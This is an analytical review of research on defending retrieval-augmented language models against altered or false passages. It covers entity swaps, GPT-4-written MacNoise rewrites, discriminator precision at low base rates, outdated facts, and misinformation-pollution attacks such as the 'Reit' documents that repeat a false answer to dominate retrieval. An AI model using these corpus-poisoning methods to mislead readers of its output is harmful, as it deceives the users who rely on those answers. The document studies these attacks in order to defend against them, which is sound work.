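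GPT-3.5's precision and recall imply that it flagged an average of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 passages per question at the three rates, while the true averages were 0.7, 1.3 and 1.9. The number of flags rose only slightly while the number of altered passages more than doubled. GPT-3.5 may have been imitating its examples, which Hong and colleagues chose so that each had a different number of altered passages. Five different numbers between zero and five have an average of at least two, which is close to GPT-3.5's average number of flags.

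The model's poor performance is a little surprising. It answered more than a third of the questions correctly in the closed-book setting, so it could have rejected some false passages from knowledge alone. It could also compare all five passages with one another, which the FiD discriminator cannot do.

One plausible reason is that the format doesn't let GPT-3.5 write out such a comparison first. The model has to list the altered passages immediately after the question, before writing down what each passage claims or what it would have answered by itself. A prompt that asked for those steps first might have made better use of the model's knowledge. The experiment therefore shows only that this instruction failed with this model, not that instructions fail in general.

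### One example or five

The case against the instruction also depends on the number of runs. Hong and colleagues report scores for combinations of one to five runs, each with its own example. They label these development-set scores, but the five-run scores match the main test results, so they almost certainly come from the test set. The next table gives the average gain over the passages-only prompt, including the setting without altered passages.

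| Runs combined | Gain from instruction | Gain from discriminator's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 3.9 |

The main results use five runs, where the instruction looks worst. It does fairly well with a single run, adding 3.0, 3.7 and 3.9 points at the three perturbation rates, between two thirds and three quarters of what the verdict adds. The single-run scores are the relevant ones for most people who write such a prompt, because they will run it only once per question, if only because five runs cost five times as much.

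A single run depends heavily on which example it contains, however, so these scores could differ with another example. More reassuringly, the order on the test set is the same for every number of runs and every perturbation rate, with the verdict beating the instruction and the instruction beating the passages-only prompt. These comparisons share the same questions and overlapping examples, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would, and the development set results for the instruction still contradict them.

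Hong and colleagues also plotted the best, average and worst EM across the five examples to measure how much the choice of example matters under each defence. The spread was much smaller with the discriminator's verdict than with the instruction. They do not report the plotted values, and five examples are few for estimating a spread.

The direction of the result makes sense, though, because under the instruction the example influences both which passages GPT-3.5 flags and how it answers. The discriminator's verdict flags the same passages whatever the example, which removes one source of variation. This helps anyone who must choose one prompt and can't test many, because an unlucky choice of example does less harm.

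Some variation between the five runs remains even with the verdict in the prompt. Combining them improved on their average score by 2.0 points on unaltered development passages and by 1.6 points at the 35% rate, but made almost no difference at 25%.

### Is the comparison fair?

The discriminator trained on about 51,000 questions with swappable answers, at the same perturbation rate as in the test. GPT-3.5 had one example per prompt, and its instruction mentions wrong information without explaining that this means a single name, place, date or number in an otherwise unchanged passage. The discriminator's large lead in precision is therefore expected, and it doesn't establish that training is better for detecting other kinds of false text.

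Hong and colleagues could have narrowed the gap somewhat by putting more examples in the prompt. Text-davinci-003 accepted 4,097 tokens, and five passages of about 100 words take up roughly 700, so a prompt with one example and one test question used well under half of the space. Two or three more examples would probably have fitted. They spread the examples over separate runs instead, which reduces the influence of any one example but doesn't let the model compare several. Even with a few more, the prompt would have contained far fewer examples than the discriminator was trained on.

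The comparison is unequal but realistic, because a developer can easily generate thousands of entity swaps and train a detector on them, or can add two sentences to the prompt. The results favour the detector if the false passages that appear later resemble those swaps. If they don't, the prompted model's accuracy should fall less, because an instruction isn't tied to one type of alteration. But that model already flags passages almost at random, so its accuracy has little room to fall.

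### Why pair a small detector with a large reader?

On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 with the discriminator scores 2.6, 4.0 and 7.8 points lower than FiD with the same discriminator at the three rates. Someone who had trained the discriminator would already have FiD, which is the better reader and much smaller than GPT-3.5.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the pairing for cases where question-answering data are scarce. A large model can answer questions after seeing a single example, but it is hard to fine-tune. The entity swap supplies plenty of labeled passages for detecting alterations, so they train a small model on that task and leave question answering to the large one.

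One difficulty with this argument is that the swap starts from questions with known answers, which are the data that are supposed to be scarce. The discriminator in the experiment was also trained jointly with a reader on the full Natural Questions training set. The argument works only if a discriminator trained on one dataset is useful for questions from another.

To test transfer to TriviaQA, Hong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the verdict of a discriminator trained only on Natural Questions. The scores below are for 256 development questions.

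| Reader and prompt | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD with discriminator | 54.7 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5, closed-book | 64.1 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT-3.5, passages only | 72.3 | 67.2 | 58.6 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction | 72.3 | 68.4 | 61.7 |
| GPT-3.5, discriminator's verdict | 74.2 | 69.9 | 65.2 |

On TriviaQA, the pairing beats FiD by 15 to 20 points. GPT-3.5 beats FiD even without passages, so most of that lead comes from its own knowledge, but the discriminator adds 1.9, 2.7 and 6.6 points to the passages-only scores. These results are much better evidence for the pairing than those on Natural Questions, because neither model had trained on TriviaQA for this experiment and the small reader alone is no longer a good substitute for the pairing.

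With the verdict, GPT-3.5 also stays above its closed-book score at the 35% rate, though by only three questions. It does so with no other prompt that includes passages. The 35% setting is milder here than on Natural Questions. About two thirds of the TriviaQA passages contain an answer, so altering 35% of all passages changes about half of the answers, compared with three quarters on Natural Questions. If three quarters of the answers had been changed, GPT-3.5 with the verdict might well have fallen below its closed-book score on TriviaQA too.

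## Altered passages written by a language model: the MacNoise test

All the false passages in these experiments came from entity swaps, so the discriminator may have learned to recognise the swaps themselves. Hong and colleagues therefore built a second set of altered passages, MacNoise (for "machine-generated noise"), in which a language model rewrites each passage to fit a new answer.

### What a classifier can learn from swaps

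In shortcut learning, a classifier relies on a by-product of how the dataset was made, so it scores well on that dataset but fails on text that lacks the by-product.

The most obvious by-product of a swap is a name that no longer fits the surrounding text, which occurred in 27.5% of the sampled swaps. In a passage for the question of who plays Tobias on the television series *NCIS*, the swap changed "Joseph Peter Spano" to "Jaeden Lieberher" but left the title, "Joe Spano", and every later "Spano" in place. A classifier could flag this passage just by comparing the title with the first sentence. The passage also still credits Spano with the role, so a careful reader could get the right answer from it.

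Swaps also involve only one type of change. They never negate a sentence or add a competing answer beside the right one, so they give a discriminator no training examples of those changes.

Aliases are a smaller problem. If the random draw replaces Samuel Clemens with Mark Twain, the passage is still true, but its training label is "altered". This seems to be rare, since Hong and colleagues judged every swapped passage in their sample to be counterfactual.

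### How the models wrote MacNoise

GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the training passages, which cover only Natural Questions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote the test passages for 256 questions from Natural Questions and 256 from TriviaQA. Both models rewrote only passages that the swap could also have altered, so the perturbation rates are the same as before. To save money, Hong and colleagues used 20 passages per training question instead of 50.

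The prompt casts the model as a "novel writing AI" that makes up a story. It contains the question, the original passage and the accepted answers, followed by three rules:

- The new passage must still answer the question and keep the names and phrases that the question mentions.
- It must be about as long as the original.
- It must not contain the original answer. If the model cannot remove the answer, the passage must at least stop supporting it.

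Hong and colleagues say in their conference slides that the length rule is meant to prevent shortcuts. For TriviaQA, they also added three good rewrites from Natural Questions to the prompt because they noticed that OpenAI's models were changing over time.

They then sorted 146 of GPT-4's passages by hand.

| Kind of rewriting | Share | What GPT-4 did |
|---|---|---|
| Local revision | 45.2% | Changed the answer and made small edits so that the rest agrees |
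| Entity replacement with matching context | 24.0% | Changed only the answer, to one that fits |
| Global revision | 21.9% | Rewrote most of the passage |
| Additional context | 8.9% | Changed the answer and added a few sentences to support it |

By these definitions, 78% of the passages are still mostly original text with a different answer. No category consists of plain negation, although the prompt suggests it. MacNoise is therefore much more fluent than the swaps, but only somewhat more varied.

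The passage on Victoria's Secret, a local revision, shows the gain in fluency.

| Detail | Original | Entity swap | MacNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Roy Raymond | Patrick Denham | John Thompson |
| Founder's wife | Gaye Raymond | Gaye Raymond | Gaye Thompson |
| Embarrassed customer | Raymond | Raymond | John |
| End of the passage | Breaks off mid-sentence | Breaks off mid-sentence | Complete sentence |

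None of the 146 sampled MacNoise passages conflicted with their own context. However, only 91.8% were counterfactual, so about 12 were labeled "altered" even though they supported no false answer.

One printed example asks when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, and the dataset's answer is 1995. GPT-4 rewrote the passage to say that they won it in 2020, with a 13–3 record under head coach Sean McDermott. The Bills did win their division that year, so the altered passage is right on this point and the original, from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, is out of date. The test still gives a discriminator credit for flagging the altered passage, and it gives a reader model that answers "2020" a score of zero.

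### Traces of the new writer

MacNoise removes mismatched names but introduces other differences between the original and altered passages. A language model writes the altered passages, while the originals are Wikipedia text. The prompt also specifies "a completely different style than the original document", which gives the discriminator a cue unrelated to truth.

The endings are another cue. The Wikipedia passages often break off mid-sentence, and a swap leaves the break in place. GPT-4 tends to finish its sentences, as it did in the passages on Victoria's Secret, the Buffalo Bills and *NCIS*. The encoder reads at most 200 tokens per input, so it may miss the end of the longest rewrites. The rewrites are also longer on average, at 123 against 106 for the swaps, despite the length rule.

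GPT-4 also had the question when it wrote. Its passage on the Bills ends by naming 2020 as the last time they won their division, which nearly repeats the question and answers it more directly than most Wikipedia paragraphs would.

A discriminator could therefore do well on MacNoise simply by recognising machine-written text. An easy check would be to have GPT-4 rewrite some passages without changing any facts and see whether the discriminator flags those too. Hong and colleagues don't report this control, though they list as a limitation that the data may still be artificial in this sense.

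### How well the discriminator finds the rewrites

The next table compares a discriminator trained and tested on swaps with one trained and tested on MacNoise. Both were trained only on Natural Questions. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Test passages | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, swaps | 93.6 / 61.3 | 98.5 / 63.8 | 96.3 / 68.7 |
| Natural Questions, MacNoise | 97.6 / 63.4 | 96.6 / 63.1 | 96.3 / 69.3 |
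| TriviaQA, swaps | 80.4 / 57.8 | 90.2 / 58.0 | 94.4 / 58.9 |
| TriviaQA, MacNoise | 94.3 / 41.7 | 94.0 / 49.2 | 93.8 / 53.2 |

On Natural Questions, the discriminator detects altered passages written by a language model as well as it detected swaps. It was trained on GPT-3.5-turbo's passages and tested on GPT-4's, so it can't depend on the quirks of a single model. It could still depend on features that both models' passages share, such as the style specified in the prompt.

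On TriviaQA, recall falls to 41.7% at the 15% rate, so the discriminator misses about 116 of the 199 altered passages. This recall is 22 points lower than on Natural Questions, compared with a drop of less than four points for swaps.

Both discriminators faced unfamiliar questions, so the questions alone don't easily explain the difference. The swap procedure was the same for both datasets, but GPT-4 wrote the TriviaQA passages with examples in its prompt, and the model itself may have changed. The larger loss on MacNoise would make sense if the discriminator had learned to detect a writing style more than factual errors. This evidence is only suggestive, because precision held up much better on MacNoise than on swaps, and part of the gap in recall may come from the MacNoise discriminator flagging passages less readily.

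### Training on one kind, testing on the other

In a more direct test, Hong and colleagues trained FiD and its discriminator on swaps, on MacNoise or on both, and tested each version on both kinds of altered passage from Natural Questions. Only the version trained on both kinds handled both. They conclude that handling different kinds of alteration requires training on all of them.

This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the discriminator doesn't rely on shortcuts. They based that claim on the transfer of swap-trained models to TriviaQA, a test that changed the questions but not the method of altering passages.

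The cross-training experiment instead keeps the questions the same and changes how the passages are altered, which makes it a much better test for shortcuts. A discriminator that recognised that the answers were false should have carried over from swaps to rewrites, since both replace the same right answer with a wrong one. It apparently did not carry over well enough, so the claim about shortcuts should probably be dropped.

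The experiment has weaknesses. Hong and colleagues plot only EM, without precision or recall, so some of the failure may come from how the reader used the encodings rather than from detection. The joint training set is also larger, because it combines the other two, although more swaps would have taught the model little about rewrites. A model that succeeds on the two kinds of alteration it was trained on may still fail on an unfamiliar kind, such as a lie written by a person.

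### What happened to the answers

The table gives average EM on MacNoise for the 256 development questions from each dataset. The paper's averages include the condition without altered passages, which the columns headed "altered only" leave out.

| Reader and defence | Natural Questions | Altered only | TriviaQA | Altered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, plain | 45.2 | 39.5 | 50.2 | 46.3 |
| FiD, with discriminator | 46.5 | 41.2 | 55.8 | 54.1 |
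| GPT-3.5, closed-book | 32.0 | 32.0 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT-3.5, passages only | 29.7 | 22.8 | 57.3 | 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction | 33.3 | 28.1 | 59.9 | 55.2 |
| GPT-3.5, discriminator's verdict | 35.0 | 29.6 | 64.7 | 60.9 |

FiD barely benefits from the discriminator on Natural Questions. The gains are 1.2, 2.3 and 1.6 points at the three perturbation rates, a difference of three to six questions that could easily be luck. On TriviaQA the discriminator adds 6.3, 4.7 and 12.2 points, even though it catches fewer of the altered passages there.

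The reason may be that fewer right answers remain on Natural Questions. At the 35% rate, about a quarter of its passages with an answer still have the right one, compared with almost half on TriviaQA. Learning to discount false passages helps a reader model little when no passage has the right answer.

GPT-3.5 scores higher with the discriminator's verdict than with the instruction, by 1.7 points on Natural Questions and 4.8 on TriviaQA. Excluding the unaltered condition, the differences are 1.5 and 5.7 points. The unaltered condition deserves little weight on Natural Questions because Hong and colleagues probably reused its scores from the swap experiment. All the scores match, including the one with the verdict, which should have come from a different discriminator.

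On Natural Questions, the instruction raises GPT-3.5's score by an average of 5.3 points when altered passages are present, nearly four fifths of what the verdict adds. Yet GPT-3.5's own flags were again no better than a coin toss, with recall of about 50% on both datasets and precision within three points of the share of altered passages. So the instruction must have helped in some other way, perhaps because a warning about false passages makes the model rely more on what it already knows. This benefit isn't dependable either, since the instruction had lowered the score at every rate on the same questions with swapped passages.

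The rewrites misled GPT-3.5 more often than the swaps did. Without any defence, its score on Natural Questions drops by 34.4 points from the unaltered condition to the 35% rate with rewrites, compared with 27.7 with swaps. At the 15% rate, GPT-3.5 already loses 43% of its correct answers to rewrites, although GPT-4 had rewritten only 31% of the passages that contained a correct answer. At most about 31% of the questions can have lost all such passages, so GPT-3.5 must often have answered from a rewritten passage when the same prompt also contained an unaltered one with the correct answer. A passage written to answer the question is probably more persuasive than one that mentions the answer in passing.

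Plain FiD loses about as much on MacNoise (34.0 points) as on swaps (34.4 points), so the paper's description of MacNoise as the more challenging test fits only one of its two reader models.

These passages mislead GPT-3.5 so easily that retrieval stops helping at lower rates than it did with swaps. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 scores 64.1 closed-book. With passages only, it scores 60.9 at the 15% rate, 53.5 at 25% and 43.0 at 35%. Adding the verdict raises these scores to 68.0, 61.7 and 53.1, but at the two higher rates it would still have done better with no passages. With swaps, the verdict kept it above its closed-book score at every rate.

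The discriminator still helps more here than it did against swaps. Linear interpolation between the measured rates gives a break-even point of about 11 to 13% altered for passages alone on the two datasets, and just over 20% with the verdict. On swapped passages from Natural Questions, the verdict moved the break-even point by only about four percentage points.

### Later uses of MacNoise

No one seems to have published an independent test of the discriminator on MacNoise. Later researchers have mostly used the dataset to study how a model chooses between a passage and its parametric knowledge, and how to steer that choice by editing the model's internal activations.

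Zhao, Devoto, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, tested three open models this way. Before steering, the models gave the memorised answer for 17 to 22% of MacNoise questions and 22 to 27% of questions in NQSwap, a set of entity swaps. Llama3-8B and Gemma-2-9B gave it less often on MacNoise than on NQSwap, which agrees with the result for GPT-3.5, while Llama2-7B gave it equally often on both.

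Zhao and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations to recognise when a passage contradicts what the model knows, and found the clearest signal in the middle layers. Such a detector has the advantage of drawing on the model's own knowledge. But the results they plot come from NQSwap, where the contradicting passages are also the swapped ones, so the classifiers may also have learned to detect traces of swapping. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) extends the method to MacNoise, where the classifiers may likewise have learned to detect traces of GPT-4's writing.

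In more recent tests, however, the MacNoise rewrites misled models less often than entity swaps did. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Without steering, the models gave only the false passage's answer in 22 to 27% of cases on MacNoise and 37 to 53% on entity swaps.

Some of this difference may come from the scoring. Lou and colleagues searched the first 256 tokens of each response for either answer. On MacNoise, more than a quarter of the responses contained both answers or neither, compared with 12 to 17% on swaps, perhaps because an answer that GPT-4 phrased freely is harder for a program to match. The models and prompts also differ, so it is unclear whether rewrites generally mislead readers more than swaps do.

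*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) uses MacNoise for the opposite purpose, as Longpre and colleagues did with swaps. In that paper, steering counts as successful when a model that had kept to the original answer switches to the altered one.

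## False alarms when altered passages are rare or facts have changed

For most questions, nobody has tampered with the passages, so a discriminator can only leave the answers unchanged or make them worse. In the first version of Hong and colleagues' paper, posted in May 2023, adding the discriminator cut FiD's EM on unaltered passages from 62.89 to 50.78. These scores match 161 and 130 correct answers on the development set of 256 questions, so FiD apparently answered 31 fewer questions correctly with the discriminator.

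### Why did the first version lose so many answers?

Hong and colleagues blame the training data, which always included altered passages, so the model learned to expect some. They also mention the limits of training one model for two tasks at once.

The first explanation is plausible. A model that always saw altered passages in training can learn to treat the least convincing passages as altered, even when all of them are sound. But if the training set included all of Natural Questions, the model did not always see altered passages, because the swap cannot replace the answers to about 35% of the training questions. The model would have seen only unaltered passages for those. The test, however, consists entirely of questions with swappable answers, and the model had few clean examples of that kind. It could have learned to expect alterations whenever a question asks for a name, place, date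 or number.

In the published version, the drop in EM almost disappears. With the discriminator, EM goes from 63.3 to 63.2 on the 1,830 test questions, a difference of about two answers, and stays at 62.5 on the development set. Hong and colleagues made two relevant changes between the versions. They added the contrastive loss to the original two-part loss and trained a separate model to match each test rate.

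The paper does not isolate the cause of the recovery, and neither change obviously explains it. The contrastive loss is undefined for a question without altered passages, so it can't directly teach the model how to handle one. Matching the rates doesn't obviously help either, because the three models were trained with alteration probabilities of 30%, 50% and 75%, none of which matches a test without alterations.

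The paper also doesn't clearly state which trained model produced the score on unaltered passages. If it was the 30% model, the 75% model might still lose many answers on such passages. If it was another model trained only on unaltered passages, its discriminator would have had no alterations to learn from, and the score would reveal little about a deployable system. The score of 63.2 is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that a discriminator trained for heavy contamination is harmless on unaltered passages.

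### The base-rate effect

A discriminator that leaves EM intact can still produce mostly wrong flags when altered passages are rare, because precision depends on how common they are. In the first version's results, precision rose from 88.18% to 94.31% and then 96.37% as the altered share of the test passages rose from 12.7% to 25.3% and then 37.7%, while recall stayed nearly constant. By the earlier formula, the false-positive rate was about 2% of the recall in all three settings, so nearly all of the rise in precision came from the larger number of altered passages rather than from better detection.

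The same effect works in the other direction. At the published 25% rate, precision was 95.77%, recall was 64.82% and altered passages made up 25.22% of the total, so

false-positive rate = 0.6482 × (0.0423 / 0.9577) × (0.2522 / 0.7478) ≈ 0.0097

or just under 1%. The next table shows what would happen to 10,000 passages if recall and the false-positive rate stayed at these values while altered passages became rarer.

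| Altered share | Altered passages | Caught | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.22% | 2,522 | 1,635 | 72 | 96% |
| 5% | 500 | 324 | 92 | 78% |
| 1% | 100 | 65 | 96 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 96 | 6% |

The number of false flags barely changes across the lower rows, because nearly all passages there are unaltered. But the number of correct flags falls toward zero. When only 0.1% of passages are altered, about fifteen out of sixteen flags are wrong.

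The assumption that both error rates stay the same is a strong one. In the published results, the models trained at the three alteration rates had false-positive rates of 0.8%, 1.0% and 1.2%, with fewer false positives when fewer training passages were altered. But with the error rates of the model trained for the 15% setting, precision would still be only about 45% when 1% of passages are altered.

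False flags probably fall mostly on passages that contain an answer, since only those were labeled "altered" in training. If all the false flags fell on such passages, the discriminator flagged about 2.8% of the unaltered passages with an answer. A collection with only 1% of its passages altered has more of these than the test did, so precision would drop from 40% to about 32%. Unfamiliar questions also raise the error rate. On TriviaQA's development set at the 15% rate, the swap-trained discriminator's false-positive rate works out to 2.6%, which would give a precision of only 18% if 1% of passages were altered.

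The flags GPT-3.5 itself wrote when given the instruction would be far worse. At its lowest false-positive rate, 33.9%, it would flag an average of 1.7 of every five passages when none is altered. If 1% of passages were altered, only 1.5% of those it flagged would be altered, hardly better than picking at random. Yet the instruction did not lower its EM on unaltered test passages. Either GPT-3.5 mostly flagged passages that did not matter to the answer, or the flags had little effect on its answers.

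### Choosing a threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lowers recall. Hong and colleagues report only one threshold, so the middle row of this table uses their measured error rates and the first and last rows use invented ones. Each row covers 10,000 passages, of which 100 are altered.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Missed | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
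| Lower | 80% | 5% | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| As measured | 65% | 1% | 35 | 96 | 40% |
| Higher | 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 10 | 83% |

Moving from the middle row to the last one lets 15 more altered passages through but avoids 86 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each mistake is. If a missed alteration is as harmful as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag a passage when its probability of being altered exceeds 0.5. If a miss is nine times as harmful, as it might be in a question about drug doses, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

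These cut-offs apply to the true probability, which differs from the discriminator's output if altered passages were more common in training than they are in use. One can correct for the difference with Bayes' rule. With odds defined as p/(1 − p), r for the altered share in training and r′ for the share in use,

corrected odds = output odds × [r′ / (1 − r′)] / [r / (1 − r)]

Suppose a discriminator trained on data in which 25.22% of passages were altered gives a passage a 0.9 probability of being altered, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of passages are altered in use, the corrected odds are about 0.27 to 1, a probability of 21%. The discriminator's output would have to reach about 0.97 before the passage was more likely altered than not, or 0.997 if only 0.1% of passages were altered.

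The correction needs a realistic estimate of r′, which may not be available. It also needs outputs that are accurate as probabilities, so that about 90% of the passages scored 0.9 in training conditions are altered. The contrastive loss may interfere with this because it rewards pushing estimates towards 0 and 1. It would be safer to collect a few thousand ordinary passages from the system's own traffic, measure what fraction the discriminator flags at each threshold, and choose a threshold that keeps this fraction tolerable. If nearly all of those passages are sound, the fraction flagged directly estimates the false-positive rate.

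### When a false alarm costs an answer

In a system that drops flagged passages, many false alarms are harmless. Losing a passage that contains no answer rarely matters, and losing one of three that support the right answer usually matters little. A false alarm does harm when it removes the only passage that held the answer, because the language model must then answer closed-book or from a remaining passage that gives a wrong answer.

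If false alarms were independent across passages, questions about well-covered facts would rarely lose all their supporting passages. At the rate estimated above, a question with one supporting passage would lose it 2.8% of the time, and a question with two would lose both less than 0.1% of the time. The problem would be worst for obscure facts, for which people most need retrieval, because they have few supporting passages and the reader is least likely to know them.

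However, the discriminator's errors on supporting passages are probably not independent, because the passages state the same fact and it evaluates each of them with the same parameters. Whatever makes it flag the fact in one passage may well make it flag the others. Softer responses to a flag, such as lowering the passage's weight, limit the damage from a single mistake but not from one repeated across every good passage.

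### True but new facts

Such mistakes would most clearly repeat when a fact has changed. When the Buffalo Bills won their division in 2020, sources that gave 1995 as the year of their last title became outdated. A discriminator whose parametric knowledge ends before 2020 could treat every updated passage as altered and every outdated one as unaltered.

Hong and colleagues named updated and outdated information as a source of conflict but did not test it. Their passages come from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and T5 appeared in 2019, so the unaltered passages were rarely newer than the model's training text. The more recent experiments below study language models that check facts or answer questions, not a perturbation discriminator. The claim that a discriminator would mistake updates for alterations is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one if the discriminator relies on stored knowledge.

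Prompted models rely partly on stored knowledge to recognise false text. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) used multiple-choice questions without evidence to find out which facts each model knew, then tested whether the model could recognise misinformation about known and unknown facts. Models did better on facts they knew, and the advantage was largest for subtle changes of meaning in claims that rest on a single fact. They could also recognise some falsehoods about unknown facts from patterns and inconsistencies in the text.

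Some detectors rely on a model's general knowledge by design. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), which deals with false medical evidence, prompts a language model to inspect a text using its "general world knowledge" and to flag claims that are false or counter-intuitive, especially if they contradict well-established medicine. A second prompt then passes the verdict to a model that answers from summaries of articles. This should work against absurd claims, but a sound new trial that overturned a standard treatment would also meet the criteria for flagging.

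Results are mixed on claims made after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. In *RealFactBench* (2025), fact-checking performance was much lower on claims made after the models' training than on claims made before 2024. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found the opposite for some models. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 72.57% on claims before its cutoff to 80.45% on later ones, and GPT-3.5's rose from 66.05% to 79.75%. Llama 3.1 8B gained about five points, while the larger Llama 3.1 70B stayed at around 55%. The paper suggests that companies may have kept adjusting the closed models with human feedback after the cutoff.

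The mix of true and false claims could also matter. If most of the later claims were false, a model that rejected everything unfamiliar would score well on them, but it would also flag true updates. Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this problem, so one would need the false-positive rate on claims that became true after the cutoff.

Giving the detector each passage's date may not prevent false alarms about changed facts, because the model may give the date too little weight. *CANDY* (2025), a benchmark for checking Chinese misinformation, lists among the models' failures cases where a model relied on information it had often seen over the temporal context that the user supplied. A discriminator like the one in FiD, which receives only the question, title and passage, would need training examples in which the date mattered.

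Wrongly flagging an updated passage may also do more damage than an ordinary false alarm. *HoH* (2025) compared retrieval results that contained current passages, outdated ones, both or neither. Adding outdated passages to current ones lowered accuracy and increased harmful outputs. Outdated passages alone were worse than no relevant passages, because models given neither kind tended to express uncertainty and produced fewer harmful outputs. A filter that removed the current passages from a mixed set would leave only the outdated ones, which was the worst of the four cases.

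### Why a higher threshold would not help

Suppose 1% of passages are altered and another 2% correctly report a fact that has changed since training (both shares are invented). A discriminator that reacted only to contradictions with its knowledge might flag 65% of each group. In 10,000 passages, it would flag 65 altered ones, 130 updates and about 94 others, for a precision of 22%. A higher threshold could remove most of the 94, but it would remove updates and alterations at about the same rate because they would get similar scores.

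Traces of the alteration could distinguish altered passages from true updates. A real update to a Wikipedia article has no mismatched names left over from a swap, so a discriminator that had learned mainly to spot such mismatches should not flag it. Relying on this shortcut weakens a discriminator against fluent lies but gives it some protection against this kind of false alarm. The FiD discriminator probably has a good deal of this protection, because its reader has so little knowledge without passages. A larger model with more knowledge might catch better-written falsehoods but also flag more true updates.

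Measuring this trade-off requires a test with both altered and updated passages. *After Retrieval, Before Generation* (2025) studies how a model chooses between its own knowledge and retrieved passages, but its design would also work here. In one condition, researchers put false facts into correct passages, and the model should rely on what it knows. In another, they used facts from Wikidata and Wikipedia that were newer than the model's cutoff, and the model should follow the passage. In a third, they corrupted passages about facts on which the model's knowledge was outdated, and the model should refuse to answer. Running a discriminator on the first two conditions would measure its recall on altered passages and its false-positive rate on updated ones.

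A fair test would also have to define what counts as a mistake. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues for judging a change of answer by the support available at the time rather than by whether the new answer turns out to be true. By that standard, a discriminator can reasonably flag an unsourced sentence that contradicts everything the model learned, even if the sentence is true. Flagging a report that has a date and comes from a reliable source is much harder to defend, but the discriminator can tell the two cases apart only if its input includes the date and the source.

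## Detecting machine-written text, warning the model, or voting

A discriminator trained on altered passages is one defence among several. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* tested three others against the same false documents: a classifier that recognises machine-written text, a warning in the prompt, and a vote among several readers. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but people still use all three approaches.

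### One false document per question

The researchers imagined someone who wants a particular question answered wrongly. They had GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003, the same retired model that Hong and colleagues used as a reader) write one document per question, in one of four ways:

- In GenRead, the model receives only the question and writes a background document. Any falsehood is its own mistake.
- In CtrlGen, it also receives a false answer and writes a document that supports it.
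- In Revise, it receives a real passage and changes as few details as possible to make it support the false answer.
- In Reit, it restates the false answer in ten different ways. The result looks odd to a person, but its target is the reader model.

One question is about the minimum effectiveness that Anthony Fauci hoped for in a COVID-19 vaccine in June 2020. The correct answer is 70 percent, but the false documents support 50 percent.

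The researchers used two sets of questions. NQ-1500 is a random sample of 1,500 Natural Questions test questions, which the system answers from the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. CovidNews has 1,534 questions about the news of 2020 and a collection of 3.3 million news passages. The researchers tested two retrievers, DPR, which compares vectors, and BM25, which matches words. They paired these with two readers, FiD, which read 100 passages, and GPT-3.5, which read ten.

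With DPR and FiD, Reit cut EM on NQ-1500 from 49.73 to 30.53, while CtrlGen and Revise cut it to between 42 and 43. The worst result was for BM25 with GPT-3.5, whose EM fell from 28.20 to 3.53 under Reit. Reit passages repeat the words of the question ten times, so a retriever that matches words ranks them highly. BM25 put at least one in the top ten for 96.8% of the questions.

Repetition also affected the reader. With DPR, Reit passages reached the top ten for 49% of the questions and Revise passages for 67%, yet GPT-3.5's score fell more with Reit (13.5 points against 9.8). False passages can't have lowered the score on questions where none reached the top ten, so the average loss on the other questions was about 27 points for Reit and 15 for Revise. Part of this difference may be because the average Reit document fills two passages and the average Revise document only one and a half.

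Giving FiD more passages to dilute the false ones hardly reduced the damage.

### A detector of authorship

The first defence was a classifier, built on the pretrained language model RoBERTa, that separates machine-written passages from human-written ones. The researchers trained it on 12,000 passages, the top ten for each of 1,200 questions, and tested it on 3,000 passages from the other 300 questions. For comparison, they trained a second version on an existing dataset of Wikipedia snippets and GPT-3's continuations of them.

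They measured both with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability, as a percentage, that the classifier gives a randomly chosen machine-written passage a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. A perfect ranking scores 100 and guessing scores 50. Unlike precision, AUROC does not depend on a threshold or on how common machine-written passages are.

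| False documents | AUROC, trained on the same kind | AUROC, trained on the GPT-3 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CtrlGen | 99.7 | 64.8 |
| Revise | 91.4 | 50.7 |
| Reit | 99.8 | 52.6 |

The classifier is excellent when its training data matches the test passages. Three students who judged CtrlGen documents against real Wikipedia passages were right only 57% of the time. With the other training data, the classifier is close to guessing, even though the researchers chose that dataset to match the test passages in genre, topic and length. A defender rarely knows which model and prompt an attacker will use, so the second column is more realistic for 2023.

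Detectors have improved since then. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, tested a commercial detector, Pangram v3, and found that it made no errors on texts longer than 50 words. It performed consistently on text from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, though it missed the output of two old OpenAI models. They did not test it against writers trying to evade detection, as an attacker would. Still, the poor transfer seen in 2023 is probably no longer the main objection to this defence.

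A bigger gap is that the researchers never used their classifier to remove passages and remeasure the answers, so there is no EM score to compare with those of the warning and the vote.

### Who wrote it is not whether it is true

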